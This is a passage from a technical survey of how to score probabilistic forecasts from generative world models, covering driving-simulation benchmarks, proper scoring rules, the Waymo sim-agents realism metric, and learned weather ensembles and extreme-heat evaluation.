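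The share of pencils falling left should be 50 points higher when the pencil leans left than when it stands upright. In the original Wan 2.2, the share rose by 26 points, with a standard error of about 10, so the model responds to the lean, but too weakly. The share rose by 8 points in the version trained on balanced data. It rose by at most 2 points in the versions trained on more left-falling examples, because their upright pencils already fell left almost every time.

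This fills only part of the gap. There are just two tilts, and the answer for one of them is certain, so a model could pass by learning that things fall the way they lean, without learning that a slight lean might mean a 70% chance and a larger one 95%. A fuller test would use a series of tilts, with probabilities from a physical simulation, and plot the model's frequencies against those probabilities in a reliability diagram. Sadeghi and colleagues mention that other starting positions for the double pendulum would give known probabilities other than 50%. These would serve the same purpose if a model could draw the pendulum.

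#### A test on real driving

A later benchmark, *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses traffic instead of dice. Its 200 situations come from Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded drives in US cities. Eleven world models each received up to two seconds of video from a car's front camera and generated 16 versions of the next six seconds. Software then measured quantities such as the distance to the car in front after four seconds.

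Each situation has only one recorded future, so Liu and colleagues used rank histograms. If a model is calibrated, the recorded value should fall outside the range of its 16 rollouts in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%. It fell outside in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, and 61% for the worst.

The software's measurements have errors, typically 1.3 metres for the distance to the car in front. To keep these errors from biasing the comparison, Liu and colleagues passed each recording through the model's video compression before measuring it, so that real and generated videos had similar flaws. When they treated one of the generated videos as if it were the recording, the ranks came out close to uniform, which suggests that the measuring method didn't cause the result.

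Only some of these failures resemble the die's. The rollouts of Orbis 2 and two other models were roughly centred but too close together, a milder form of the concentration seen in CaliBench. Others, such as Epona, mainly had the wrong average, which more varied rollouts would not fix. Epona and LTX-2.5 moved the camera car too far forward, and several models already had the wrong speed in the first second.

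Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models' forecasts depend on the video. For each type of situation, they compared each model's CRPS with that of a baseline that ignores the video and draws its forecasts from all situations of that type. Nine of the eleven models beat the baseline, and Orbis 2's error was 56% lower than the baseline's. Most of the models therefore adjust their forecasts to the scene, but the adjusted forecasts are too confident or off-centre.

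As in CaliBench and PAWBench, the results show that current generators leave out too many possible futures. The three benchmarks have too few models in common to show whether a model's performance on dice scenes predicts its performance on road scenes. Sadeghi and colleagues proposed testing this directly, which would require running the same models on both kinds of scene.

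## Scoring whole trajectories and videos

Two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Exactly one goes first, and each is equally likely to do so. A simulator that draws the two drivers' choices independently forecasts each car correctly on its own, because each car goes half the time. But in a quarter of its rollouts both cars drive onto the bridge, and in another quarter both wait.

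If going is coded as +1 and waiting as −1, the forecast for each car is an even split between the two values, so its CRPS is 0.5 whichever choice the driver makes. A simulator that always sends exactly one car also gets 0.5 per car. No score computed separately for each car can distinguish the two simulators, however many bridges the test includes.

Scoring pixels separately has the same problem. Suppose a generator drew each pixel at the fork's two exits independently, with a 70% chance of being bright at the left exit and a 30% chance at the right. Each pixel would have the right probability of being bright, but the videos would show two patches of static instead of a ball.

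Best-of-$K$ distances such as minADE can also miss the conflict if testers look for the closest rollout separately for each car. If both cars go in one rollout and both wait in another, each car always has a perfect match in one of the two, although neither rollout could really happen. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this separate version with joint minADE, which requires a single rollout to match all the cars at once.

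### Energy, variogram and kernel scores

The energy score, the version of CRPS for vectors, has the formula

$$\mathrm{ES}(F, y) = E\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac12 E\lVert X - X'\rVert.$$

Here $y$ is the recorded vector, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance.

At the bridge, rollouts from the correct simulator match the recording or get both cars' choices wrong (a distance of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$), equally often. The mean distance to the recording is 1.41, two rollouts are also 1.41 apart on average, and the score is 0.71. A simulator that makes the two choices independently matches the recording a quarter of the time, gets one car wrong half the time (a distance of 2) and gets both wrong a quarter of the time. Its mean distance is 1.71 and its energy score is 0.85, which is worse than the correct simulator's.

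One can also raise the distances to a power $\beta$. Schlegel (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that the score is strictly proper for any $\beta$ between 0 and 2. At $\beta = 2$, it becomes the squared error of the forecast's mean. Both simulators have a mean of zero for each car, so they would get the same score, 2.

The variogram score looks only at differences between components:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F, y) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\Bigl(|y_i - y_j|^p - E|X_i - X_j|^p\Bigr)^2.$$

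The tester chooses the weights $w_{ij}$ and the power $p$. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a 2015 comparison in which Scheuerer and Hamill got the best discrimination with $p = 0.5$ and recommended giving more weight to pairs of components that are close together.

| Simulator | CRPS per car | Energy score | Variogram score ($p = 0.5$, all weights 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
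| Independent choices | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Both go or both wait, equally often | 0.5 | 1.29 | 4 |
| Car A always goes first | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0 |

In the last row, the collapsed simulator always has car A go first, yet it gets a perfect variogram score because the two choices always differ, as they should. Adding the same constant to every component wouldn't change the score either. The variogram score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it works best alongside a score of each component's own distribution.

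Kernel scores are a larger family that includes the energy score. They replace the straight-line distance with another measure of dissimilarity $g$:

$$S_g(F, y) = E\,g(X, y) - \tfrac12 E\,g(X, X').$$

The score is proper if $g$ is negative definite, a technical condition that the straight-line distance meets. The function $g = 1 - e^{-d^2/2h^2}$ also meets it, where $d$ is the distance and $h$ is a width the tester chooses. It treats futures much closer together than $h$ as the same and those much further apart as completely different. With this $g$, the average penalty for a wrong forecast is half the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which machine-learning researchers often use to compare two sets of samples.

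At the bridge, a very small width $h$ gives the correct simulator 0.25 and the independent one 0.375. The independent simulator's score is 50% higher, compared with 21% higher under the energy score. But the choices at the bridge are discrete, so rollouts can match the recording exactly. With real trajectories, no rollout matches exactly, so if $h$ is too small, every varied forecast scores about one half. If $h$ is too large, the score depends almost entirely on the forecast's mean.

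### What happens in many dimensions

If each scene has ten such bridges and 20 cars, the independent simulator gets all ten bridges right in fewer than one rollout in 1,000. Yet its energy score is 3.14, against 3.12 for the correct simulator, so the gap shrinks from 21% to 0.8%. With 64 bridges and 128 cars, the gap would be about 0.1%.

This happens because random vectors in many dimensions are all about the same distance apart. Two rollouts of the ten-bridge scene differ in about ten cars on average, whether or not the simulator coordinates the cars at each bridge. Coordination changes only how much the distance varies around that average, which barely affects the energy score.

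A small gap also takes more data to detect. With 32 rollouts per scene and the fair version of the score, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 20 scenes with one bridge each, or about 360 scenes with ten bridges each.

Published assessments support this. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn, citing a 2013 study by Pinson, that the energy score may lose discriminatory power in higher dimensions, and Schlegel describes it as fairly insensitive to wrong correlations. The variogram score distinguishes the simulators better, giving 180 for the correct one and 190 for the independent one. Most of that total comes from pairs of cars at different bridges, which don't interact. If the tester gives weight only to pairs at the same bridge, the scores are 0 and 10, but the tester has to know in advance which cars interact.

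The distance between two vectors also depends on the units of their components. If a vector contains positions in metres and headings in radians, the positions dominate the distance. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend standardising the components before computing the energy score. For a video with hundreds of millions of pixel values, standardising isn't enough, because differences in leaves, shadows and camera noise would outweigh the one difference that matters.

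### Scoring chosen features

A tester can instead reduce each future to a few numbers and score those. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen suggest maxima, minima and totals, which depend on how the components vary together. For the bridge, a natural choice is the number of cars that drive onto it. The correct simulator always forecasts one car and has a CRPS of 0. The independent simulator forecasts zero, one or two cars with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and has a CRPS of 0.125.

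The score is still proper after this step. A simulator with the true distribution over futures also has the true distribution of $T$, the function that computes the feature, so no other simulator can get a better expected score. But any simulator with the right distribution of $T$ does equally well, even if it gets everything else wrong. For example, a simulator in which car A always goes first gets a perfect score on the number of cars, and so would a simulator in which the one car flies across.

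Adding car A's choice as a second feature catches the first of these, and in this tiny example the two features together determine everything, which is unusual. A traffic simulator could have the right distributions of speeds and of gaps between cars, yet wrongly put the fastest cars in the smallest gaps. Scoring speed and gap as a pair would reveal this error, which separate scores would miss.

Rank histograms can use features in the same way. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated ten-step trajectories in which every step had the right distribution but the correlation between steps was wrong. A rank histogram for any one step would be flat, but they found the error by ranking whole trajectories, for example by their average rank over the ten steps.

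A tester may also weight some features more heavily, as long as the weights are fixed beforehand. Weights that depend on the outcome make the score improper. If the Brier score at the fork counted double whenever the ball went right, the best forecast for left would be $0.7/(0.7 + 0.6) \approx 0.54$ instead of 0.7.

### Fréchet Video Distance

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) takes its features from a neural network trained on video. The tester runs many real and many generated videos through the network and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each collection. FVD is then

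$$\lVert \mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. The older Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does the same for single images.

FVD pools all the scenes before it compares anything. Take one scene in which the ball always goes left and another in which it always goes right, and suppose a model swaps their futures. The generated collection contains exactly the same videos as the real one, so FVD is zero, but every forecast is wrong. On the Brier score the model gets 1 in both scenes, the worst possible result. (If the clips included the starting image, the network might notice the mismatch.)

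Montali and colleagues gave this pooling as a reason not to base a traffic benchmark on such a distance, because a single mean and covariance for a whole test set are not very sensitive to individual examples. They found the same weakness when they compared the overall distributions of simulated and recorded quantities such as speed.

FVD doesn't always match human judgments either. In *MAD*, Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues (2026) adapted the video generator LTX to driving in two stages. The adapted model, MAD-LTX, first generates a moving sketch of the cars, people and lanes, then turns the sketch into realistic video. For comparison, they fine-tuned LTX in the ordinary way with the same compute budget. Computer vision researchers who specialise in driving compared videos from the two models without knowing which was which.

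| Model size | FVD, ordinary fine-tuning | FVD, MAD-LTX | Preferred ordinary fine-tuning | Preferred MAD-LTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 67.2 | 92.8 | 16 | 29 |
| 13 billion parameters | 69.6 | 59.6 | 15 | 33 |

At the smaller size, the model that people liked less has a clearly better FVD. At the larger size, FVD and human preference agree. The preference at the smaller size is not overwhelming. If the figures are vote counts, judges with no preference would split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time. Rahimi and colleagues concluded that FVD is a poor guide to perceived quality in driving and relied on human preferences instead.

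Neither measure tests the probabilities, but a separate experiment came closer. Rahimi and colleagues generated six videos from each of 1,500 starting points and estimated the camera car's path in each video. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the average distance between paths from the same starting point was 1.01 m for both the original LTX and MAD-LTX, but 0.63 m after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore made the futures much less varied. It also raised minADE from 4.14 m to 5.83 m, so the loss of variety did not improve accuracy.

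### How the Waymo challenge scores a simulator

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores simulators with the realism meta-metric, which compares the simulated futures for each scene with that scene's recorded future. A simulator that swapped futures between scenes would therefore score badly.

1. The simulator generates 32 rollouts of 8 seconds for each scene, in steps of a tenth of a second. At every step, the simulated road users have to respond to what the others have just done. The self-driving car needs its own separate controller, so that engineers could replace it with the one they want to test.
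2. For each scored road user, software computes nine features. Four describe its motion: speed, acceleration, and the rates at which its heading and its turning speed change. Three concern other road users: the distance to the nearest one, the time to collision with the one ahead, and whether a collision occurs. The other two are the distance to the edge of the road and whether the road user leaves the road.
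3. The values of each feature from the rollouts go into a histogram, and 0.1 is added to the count in every bin so that none is empty.
4. The share of the histogram in the bin that contains the recorded value is the likelihood of that value. The likelihoods for all the time steps are combined into a geometric mean.
5. A weighted average over the nine features gives the scene's score, and the average over scenes gives the final score, between 0 and 1. Higher is better. In the 2023 version, collisions and leaving the road counted double.

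Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score for one scene as

$$\mathrm{RMM} = \sum_{d} w_d \Bigl[\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat P_{d,a}\bigl(k^*_{d,a,t}\bigr)\Bigr]^{1/|V|}.$$

Here $d$ is the feature, $w_d$ its weight, $a$ the road user and $t$ the time step. $V$ is the set of scored $(a, t)$ pairs, $k^*$ is the bin that contains the recorded value, and $\hat P$ is the share of simulated values in that bin. The reported number of bins is 20.

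The interaction features make the metric sensitive to the mistake at the bridge. If the cars' choices were independent, each car would have the right distribution of speeds, but there would be too many collisions. The metric would be less sensitive to the rollouts in which both cars wait, since neither car collides or leaves the road.

#### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Montali and colleagues published these scores with the first challenge, after a correction to the collision and off-road features:

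| Simulator (2023) | Realism score | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.155 | 50.7 m |
| Constant velocity | 0.287 | 7.9 m |
| Wayformer, 32 identical rollouts | 0.575 | 2.5 m |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 2.1 m |
| MVTE, the winner | 0.645 | 3.9 m |
| Copy of the recorded future | 0.722 | 0 m |

Montali and colleagues turned Wayformer, a motion prediction model, into a simulator by repeating its most likely trajectory 32 times. The simulator had a lower average displacement error than MVTE, as expected since that metric rewards a single best guess, but a much worse realism score. Sampling varied trajectories from Wayformer instead improved the realism score by 11%.

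In March 2026, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues reported 0.7865 for AutoWorld, just ahead of 0.7857 for RLFTSim. These are the highest of the recent published scores. Scores from different versions of the leaderboard are not comparable because the scale has changed, so although both scores are higher than the one for a perfect copy of the recorded future, they do not show better performance. For example, *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists constant velocity at 0.3985 on the 2025 leaderboard, which is higher than in 2023 even though the method is the same.

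The leading simulators now have very similar realism scores, and it is hard to say what a difference of 0.0008 means. For comparison, *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gave simulators hints taken from the recorded future, such as a rough sketch of each car's path. The hints reduced the position error by up to 83% but raised the realism score by only 0.02 to 0.03. Even partial knowledge of what happened next therefore raises the score only slightly, though by far more than the gap between first and second place.

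A higher realism score doesn't imply safer driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares simulated drivers that learned mainly by practising against copies of themselves with SMART, a model that imitates recorded traffic by predicting each road user's next movement. SMART scored 0.755 for realism and the best self-taught drivers scored 0.725, but SMART collided more and completed fewer of its trips.

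*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the challenge scores only designated road users, so the others can misbehave with little effect on the score. The paper therefore also reports collisions and traffic violations for every moving road user in the scene.

#### Time steps and histograms

The histogram combines values from all 80 time steps. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated car could do the right thing at a slightly different moment from the recorded one. As a result, even a copy of the recording doesn't score 1. If a car stands still for four seconds and then drives at 10 m/s for four seconds, half the values in the histogram are at each speed. Every recorded value has a likelihood of 0.5, so the copy scores 0.5 for speed.

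Combining time steps also mixes up variation between trajectories with variation within a single trajectory. Suppose a driver either waits for the full eight seconds or drives on immediately at 10 m/s, each with a probability of one half. A correct simulator produces a histogram split evenly between the two speeds. A simulator in which the car always waits for four seconds and then goes, which never happens in reality, produces the same histogram and gets the same score for speed. The acceleration feature would detect the sudden start, but only in one of the 80 steps.

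The 0.1 added to each bin determines how much a complete miss lowers the score. With 32 rollouts and 80 steps, there are 2,560 simulated speeds for each car, so an otherwise empty bin has a likelihood of about 1 in 26,000. If the recorded speed lands in empty bins for 10 of the 80 steps, the geometric mean falls by 72%, or by 62% if 1 is added instead of 0.1. Neither 0.1 nor 1 is more correct, so the penalty for overconfidence is partly a convention. The bins also hide any error smaller than a bin.

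#### Is the score still proper?

Montali and colleagues describe their approach as an approximate log-likelihood, and the logarithmic score is strictly proper. If the challenge averaged the logarithms over scenes, the score would still be proper for the histogrammed features, apart from small effects of smoothing and of having only 32 rollouts. It would not be strictly proper, because the features and the combined time steps leave out information.

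But the challenge converts the logarithms back into likelihoods before averaging over scenes, which changes the best strategy. Suppose the only scored road user is a driver who waits for the full eight seconds with probability 0.7 and otherwise drives on. Ignoring smoothing, the speed score is then the improper linear score, so a simulator in which the driver always waits beats the correct one by 0.7 to 0.58, as "always left" did at the fork. If the challenge averaged the logarithms instead, the correct simulator would score far higher.

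The distortion shrinks when a scene contains many independent events, because the geometric mean combines them before the conversion. Suppose $n$ drivers face the same choice independently, each waiting with probability $p$. The expected score is highest for the forecast $q$ that satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

For $p = 0.7$, the best forecast is 0.84 with two drivers and 0.72 with ten. The metric is therefore close to proper when a scene has many separate sources of uncertainty, and badly improper when one decision dominates. Eighty time steps don't count as 80 sources if they all follow from the same decision.

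The 11% gain from varied rollouts is consistent with this calculation, which shows only that a simulator with the true probabilities could raise its score by exaggerating them. Varied rollouts help when a simulator can't identify the most likely outcome, or when small variations would otherwise leave the recorded values in empty bins.

Collisions are a worrying case because each road user either has one or doesn't. If a particular road user had a 2% chance of a collision, a correct simulator would score about 0.96 on that feature, and one that never produced a collision would score 0.98. Montali and colleagues noticed that several teams had added steps to remove collisions, and warned that this could trim the tail of the true distribution. They suggested adding more recordings of collisions and near misses to the data. That would help, but simulators would still score better by leaving out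 rare events as long as the challenge averages likelihoods.

The side effects of removing collisions can outweigh the benefit. Wang and colleagues used driving rules to steer a simulator called CAT-K away from bad moves. Its collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but its realism score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7611. Its minADE rose from 1.99 m to 2.37 m, which suggests that the rules also removed some realistic futures.

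#### Training on the metric

Ahmadi and colleagues took SMART and used reinforcement learning to improve its realism score directly. The difficulty is that the metric gives one number to a set of 32 rollouts, while reinforcement learning works better with a reward for each. They compute the score again with each rollout left out in turn. Writing $\mathrm{RMM}_{-i}$ for the score without rollout $i$, the reward for that rollout is

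$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{RMM}_{-j} - \mathrm{RMM}_{-i}.$$

A rollout earns a positive reward if removing it leaves a set that scores worse than average. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that training on these rewards improves, on average, the expected score of a set of $N - 1$ rollouts. They also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

This is a better design than the one in *RLVR-World*, which rewarded each rollout of a robot video for being close to the recording. Ahmadi and colleagues reject distance as a reward because, once a simulated car has left the recorded path, swerving back onto it may not be the most realistic next move. Their reward for each rollout also depends on the others. If the recorded car turned right and only one rollout did the same, that rollout gets a large reward because the others missed the turn.

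The reward still has the metric's faults. When a driver waits for the full eight seconds with probability 0.7, the expected score rises with every increase in the simulated probability of waiting, so training pushes towards a simulator in which the driver always waits. Only the penalty and the scene's other sources of uncertainty counteract this. Testers can't tell from a higher realism score whether this has happened, because the shift towards always waiting also raises the score. They could check by comparing rank histograms for features such as speed at a fixed time, or the Brier score for whether a driver yields, before and after training.

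A model can score high without being trained on the metric. AutoWorld learned only by imitation, with no reward for realism, and its score matches RLFTSim's.

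## Learned weather models and extreme events

Developers of learned weather models use proper scoring rules to train their models as well as test them. Early successes such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, by minimising squared error. Their average errors were low, but their weather maps were too smooth, so developers began training models with proper scoring rules.

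Suppose a storm will hit town A with probability 0.7 and town B with probability 0.3, bringing winds of 25 m/s to the town it hits and 5 m/s to the other. As with the two ghostly balls, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average, 19 m/s for A and 11 m/s for B, so a warning set to go off at 20 m/s would not go off in either town. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, explain this incentive to average as a "double penalty". A forecast that puts a sharp storm over the wrong town is penalized once for predicting a storm there and again for missing it in the other town, so a model scores better by smoothing the storm out.

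### Training a model to produce an ensemble

GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, avoids the blur by using diffusion, the method behind most video generators. It uses the recent weather to turn random noise into a sharp map, and different noise produces a different forecast. According to Nordhagen and colleagues, diffusion models typically need 10 to 100 steps for each forecast, so running them takes a lot of computation.

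The other approach keeps the network of a single-forecast model but changes how it is trained. AIFS-CRPS, the model behind ECMWF's AIFS Ensemble, and Google DeepMind's FGN (Functional Generative Networks) both use this approach. In each round of training, the network receives the same starting weather two or more times, with different random noise added inside the network each time. Training adjusts the network to lower the CRPS, which measures the resulting forecasts against the weather that followed. Each forecast takes about as much computation as one from a single-forecast model, and the trained network can produce any number of them.

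With so few members, the uncorrected CRPS would teach the model to be overconfident, but the fair version has a quirk of its own. For two members it is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\bigr)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|,$$

which is zero whenever the outcome $y$ lies between them. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, forecasts of 0 and 40 score as well as forecasts of 19 and 21. (Over many cases the true distribution still has the best average.) AIFS-CRPS uses an "almost fair" version that subtracts slightly less of the spread. With the setting that Nordhagen and colleagues chose for their own model, the wide pair scores 0.5 and the narrow pair 0.025.

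CRPS computed at single grid points doesn't measure whether the values at neighbouring points are consistent with each other. Nordhagen and colleagues' model, which covers the Nordic countries at a resolution of 2.5 km, produced incoherent maps when trained on this score alone. They fixed this by also training it on the CRPS of the map's Fourier coefficients, which describe how much the map varies at each spatial scale. The resulting ensemble's CRPS was 13% lower than that of the region's physics-based ensemble for temperature and 10% lower for air pressure, with smaller differences for wind and rain. The model still underestimated the peak winds of Storm Dave.

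FGN adds a short list of random numbers that affects the whole network, which may make it harder for neighbouring points to vary independently. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest model built on FGN and another source of overconfidence. A model learns how much spread it needs from its errors on the training data, but its errors on new weather are larger. WeatherNext 3 compensates with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. During training, dropout switches off the same parts for every ensemble member, so the model can't rely on it for spread. In real forecasts, it switches off different parts for each member, which widens the ensemble.

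#### An early comparison with adversarial training

Training a generator on scoring rules predates these models. Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, compared it with adversarial training, in which a generator learns to fool a second network. Adversarial training is unstable and prone to mode collapse. In their main weather test, they predicted the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere three days ahead, on a coarse global grid of 32 by 64 points. They measured calibration by how far the coverage of the forecast intervals was from the intended coverage.

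| Training method | Calibration error | Normalised error of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, with extra scores for small patches of the map | 0.055 | 0.119 |
| Energy score | 0.086 | 0.121 |
| Adversarial, improved version (WGAN-GP) | 0.101 | 0.130 |
| Adversarial, original version, tuned for calibration | 0.313 | 0.249 |
| Adversarial, original version, tuned for accuracy | 0.485 | 0.157 |

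The gap between the plain energy score and the better adversarial method is small. Stronger evidence for scoring rules comes from two chaotic Lorenz systems, which are small enough that Pacchiardi and colleagues could try 1,568 settings of WGAN-GP. On one system, the best-calibrated setting had a slightly lower calibration error than the energy score (0.027 against 0.038), but its average forecast had nearly 12 times the error. The energy score did well on both measures after a search over only six learning rates. Not every scoring rule worked as well, and a kernel score had a calibration error of 0.22 on the other Lorenz system. Adversarial training can also succeed with enough effort. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the rain model DGMR, which took a lot of hand-tuning and computing power.

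### Operational ensembles

ECMWF's AIFS Ensemble has run alongside the physics-based IFS ensemble since 1 July 2025. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS 2.0*, the second version replaced the first on 12 May 2026 and produces 51 forecasts of the next 15 days, four times a day. WeatherNext 3 is also operational and issues a new 64-member forecast every hour. In December 2026, Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* announced experimental ECMWF forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

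When it launched AIFS, ECMWF (2025) reported that the model outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. For wind, however, Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found that forecasts from IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, were substantially better at every lead time from one to 15 days. They compared 50 members of each model's ensemble with measurements from 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. Statistical correction, which learns from past forecasts how to adjust an ensemble's average and spread, removed much of the gap, and IFS then kept a significant lead mostly in the first days. Part of the uncorrected gap may come from AIFS's coarser grid (about 30 km, against 9 km for IFS), which smooths out the hills and coasts that shape local wind. According to Kocsis and Baran, AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy as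 IFS.

A weather service can combine learned and physics-based forecasts. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues, whose UK temperature comparison mostly favoured the Met Office's physics-based ensemble over AIFS, also mixed the two, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was better at each lead time. The mixture had a better CRPS than either ensemble at every lead time. Mixing AIFS with ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble helped less, because their errors are more alike.

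### Turning single forecasts into distributions

Many learned weather models still produce a single forecast rather than a probability distribution. Comparing them with physics-based models on squared error may be unfair, because the learned models were trained to minimise it. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, propose using the same method to convert every model's single-valued forecasts into distributions, then scoring the distributions.

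The method takes a model's past forecasts for one place and the outcomes that followed. It assigns each forecast value a distribution, choosing the distributions that minimize the average CRPS without letting a higher forecast lead to a lower distribution. Suppose forecasts of 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees preceded temperatures of 11, 15, 13 and 18. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both forecasts an even split between 13 and 15 degrees. The first and last forecasts get distributions that put probability 1 on 11 and 18 degrees, respectively. The CRPS values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their average, 0.25 degrees, is the model's *potential CRPS*.

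Adding five degrees to every forecast would not change the potential CRPS, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. In a simulation, Gneiting and colleagues compared four forecasters who had identical information but each reported a different quantity (the mean, the median, a high quantile or a raw weather index). Their root-mean-square errors ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

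On real forecasts for 2020, GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast, for pressure, temperature and wind at all five lead times from one to ten days, when both started from the same ECMWF analysis. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature. The potential CRPS of HRES was close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, so single forecasts and ensembles can be compared at least roughly. It was slightly better than the ensemble's CRPS one day ahead and worse after a week, when an ensemble has information about the day's uncertainty that a single forecast can't convey.

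The score is only "potential" because the method fits the distributions to the same outcomes it uses for scoring, and it removes miscalibration first. At the tilted forks, it would correct the overconfident 100/0 forecaster to 90/10 and give it the same score as the 90/10 forecaster, 0.09. The measure therefore shows how much information a forecast contains, but it can't reveal mode collapse. It also treats each variable and place separately.

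### The forecaster's dilemma

People care most about forecasts of extreme weather, but testing models only on days when it happened rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. Suppose dangerous heat occurs on 5% of days, with no warning signs. An honest forecaster says 5% every day, and an alarmist says 100%. On the hot days alone, the alarmist gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the honest forecaster gets 0.90. Over all days, the honest forecaster gets 0.0475 and the alarmist 0.95. Lerch and colleagues analysed this problem, called the *forecaster's dilemma*, in 2017. Leaving out the ordinary days gives them a weight of zero, and weighting a proper score by the outcome makes it improper.

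The remedy is to choose a threshold in advance and score every day. The Brier score for exceeding the threshold tests whether a model predicts the event's occurrence. To test intensity too, one can use the *threshold-weighted CRPS*, which counts only the part of the CRPS integral above the threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

An equivalent method is to raise every value below the threshold to the threshold and compute the ordinary CRPS. With a threshold of 35 degrees, an ensemble of 31, 33, 36 and 38 becomes 35, 35, 36 and 38. If the temperature reaches 37 degrees, the score is 0.875. If it reaches only 30 degrees, the outcome also becomes 35 and the score is 0.375, a penalty for the two members that predicted extreme heat. An outcome of 20 degrees would get the same score, because differences below the threshold don't count.

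A good score still doesn't guarantee trustworthy probabilities for extremes, and a flat PIT histogram doesn't either, because extremes contribute so few cases to it. *Tail calibration* sets two conditions. Exceedances of the threshold must happen as often as the forecasts imply on average:

$$P(Y>t)=E[1-F(t)].$$

When the observed value passes the threshold, it must also look like a random draw from the part of the forecast above that threshold. A forecast that gives a 10% chance of passing 35 degrees and a 2% chance of passing 38 implies that a fifth of the days above 35 will also pass 38.

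Models can fail this test even when they are flexible and well trained. Wessel and colleagues forecast UK wind speeds with simple statistical formulas, neural networks that output a distribution's parameters, and generative models. None was calibrated for extreme winds. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss improved calibration for extreme winds but worsened it overall.

### Record-breaking heat

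*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes? (2026)* describes seemingly conflicting results in the literature. Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that learned models were slightly better than physics-based ones at predicting the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. But in a global study published in 2026, Zhang and others compared three learned models with an ECMWF physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and concluded that the learned models were worse.

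*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) revised that conclusion for heat. Its main objection is that the earlier study compared single forecasts of different kinds. A model trained on squared error estimates the average of the possible temperatures, which is rarely a record. HRES forecasts one physically possible future, so it can reach a record or overshoot it. When a record was broken, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80% of the time. Looking only at those occasions makes HRES seem the better forecast, which is an example of the forecaster's dilemma.

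Wessel and colleagues therefore tested ensembles, comparing WeatherNext 2 (which uses FGN) and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) with the IFS ensemble. They also included a version of IFS corrected by fitting a normal distribution at each location, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The test covered temperatures over all land in 2022, up to five days ahead. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour, so the thresholds were fixed in advance. They used the fair versions of the scores because the ensembles had between 50 and 64 members.

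| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Corrected IFS | IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS improvement over IFS | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Brier score improvement for records | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Actual records divided by forecast records | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records hotter than every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The first three rows are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last gives the range over all lead times. IFS's ensemble was too narrow, so records occurred 48% more often than it forecast. The corrected IFS forecast too many. The last row counts only occasions when a record occurred, which favors overprediction, so the corrected IFS looks as good as the learned models there. The Brier score also counts false alarms, and on it WeatherNext 2 was about 12% better than the corrected IFS.

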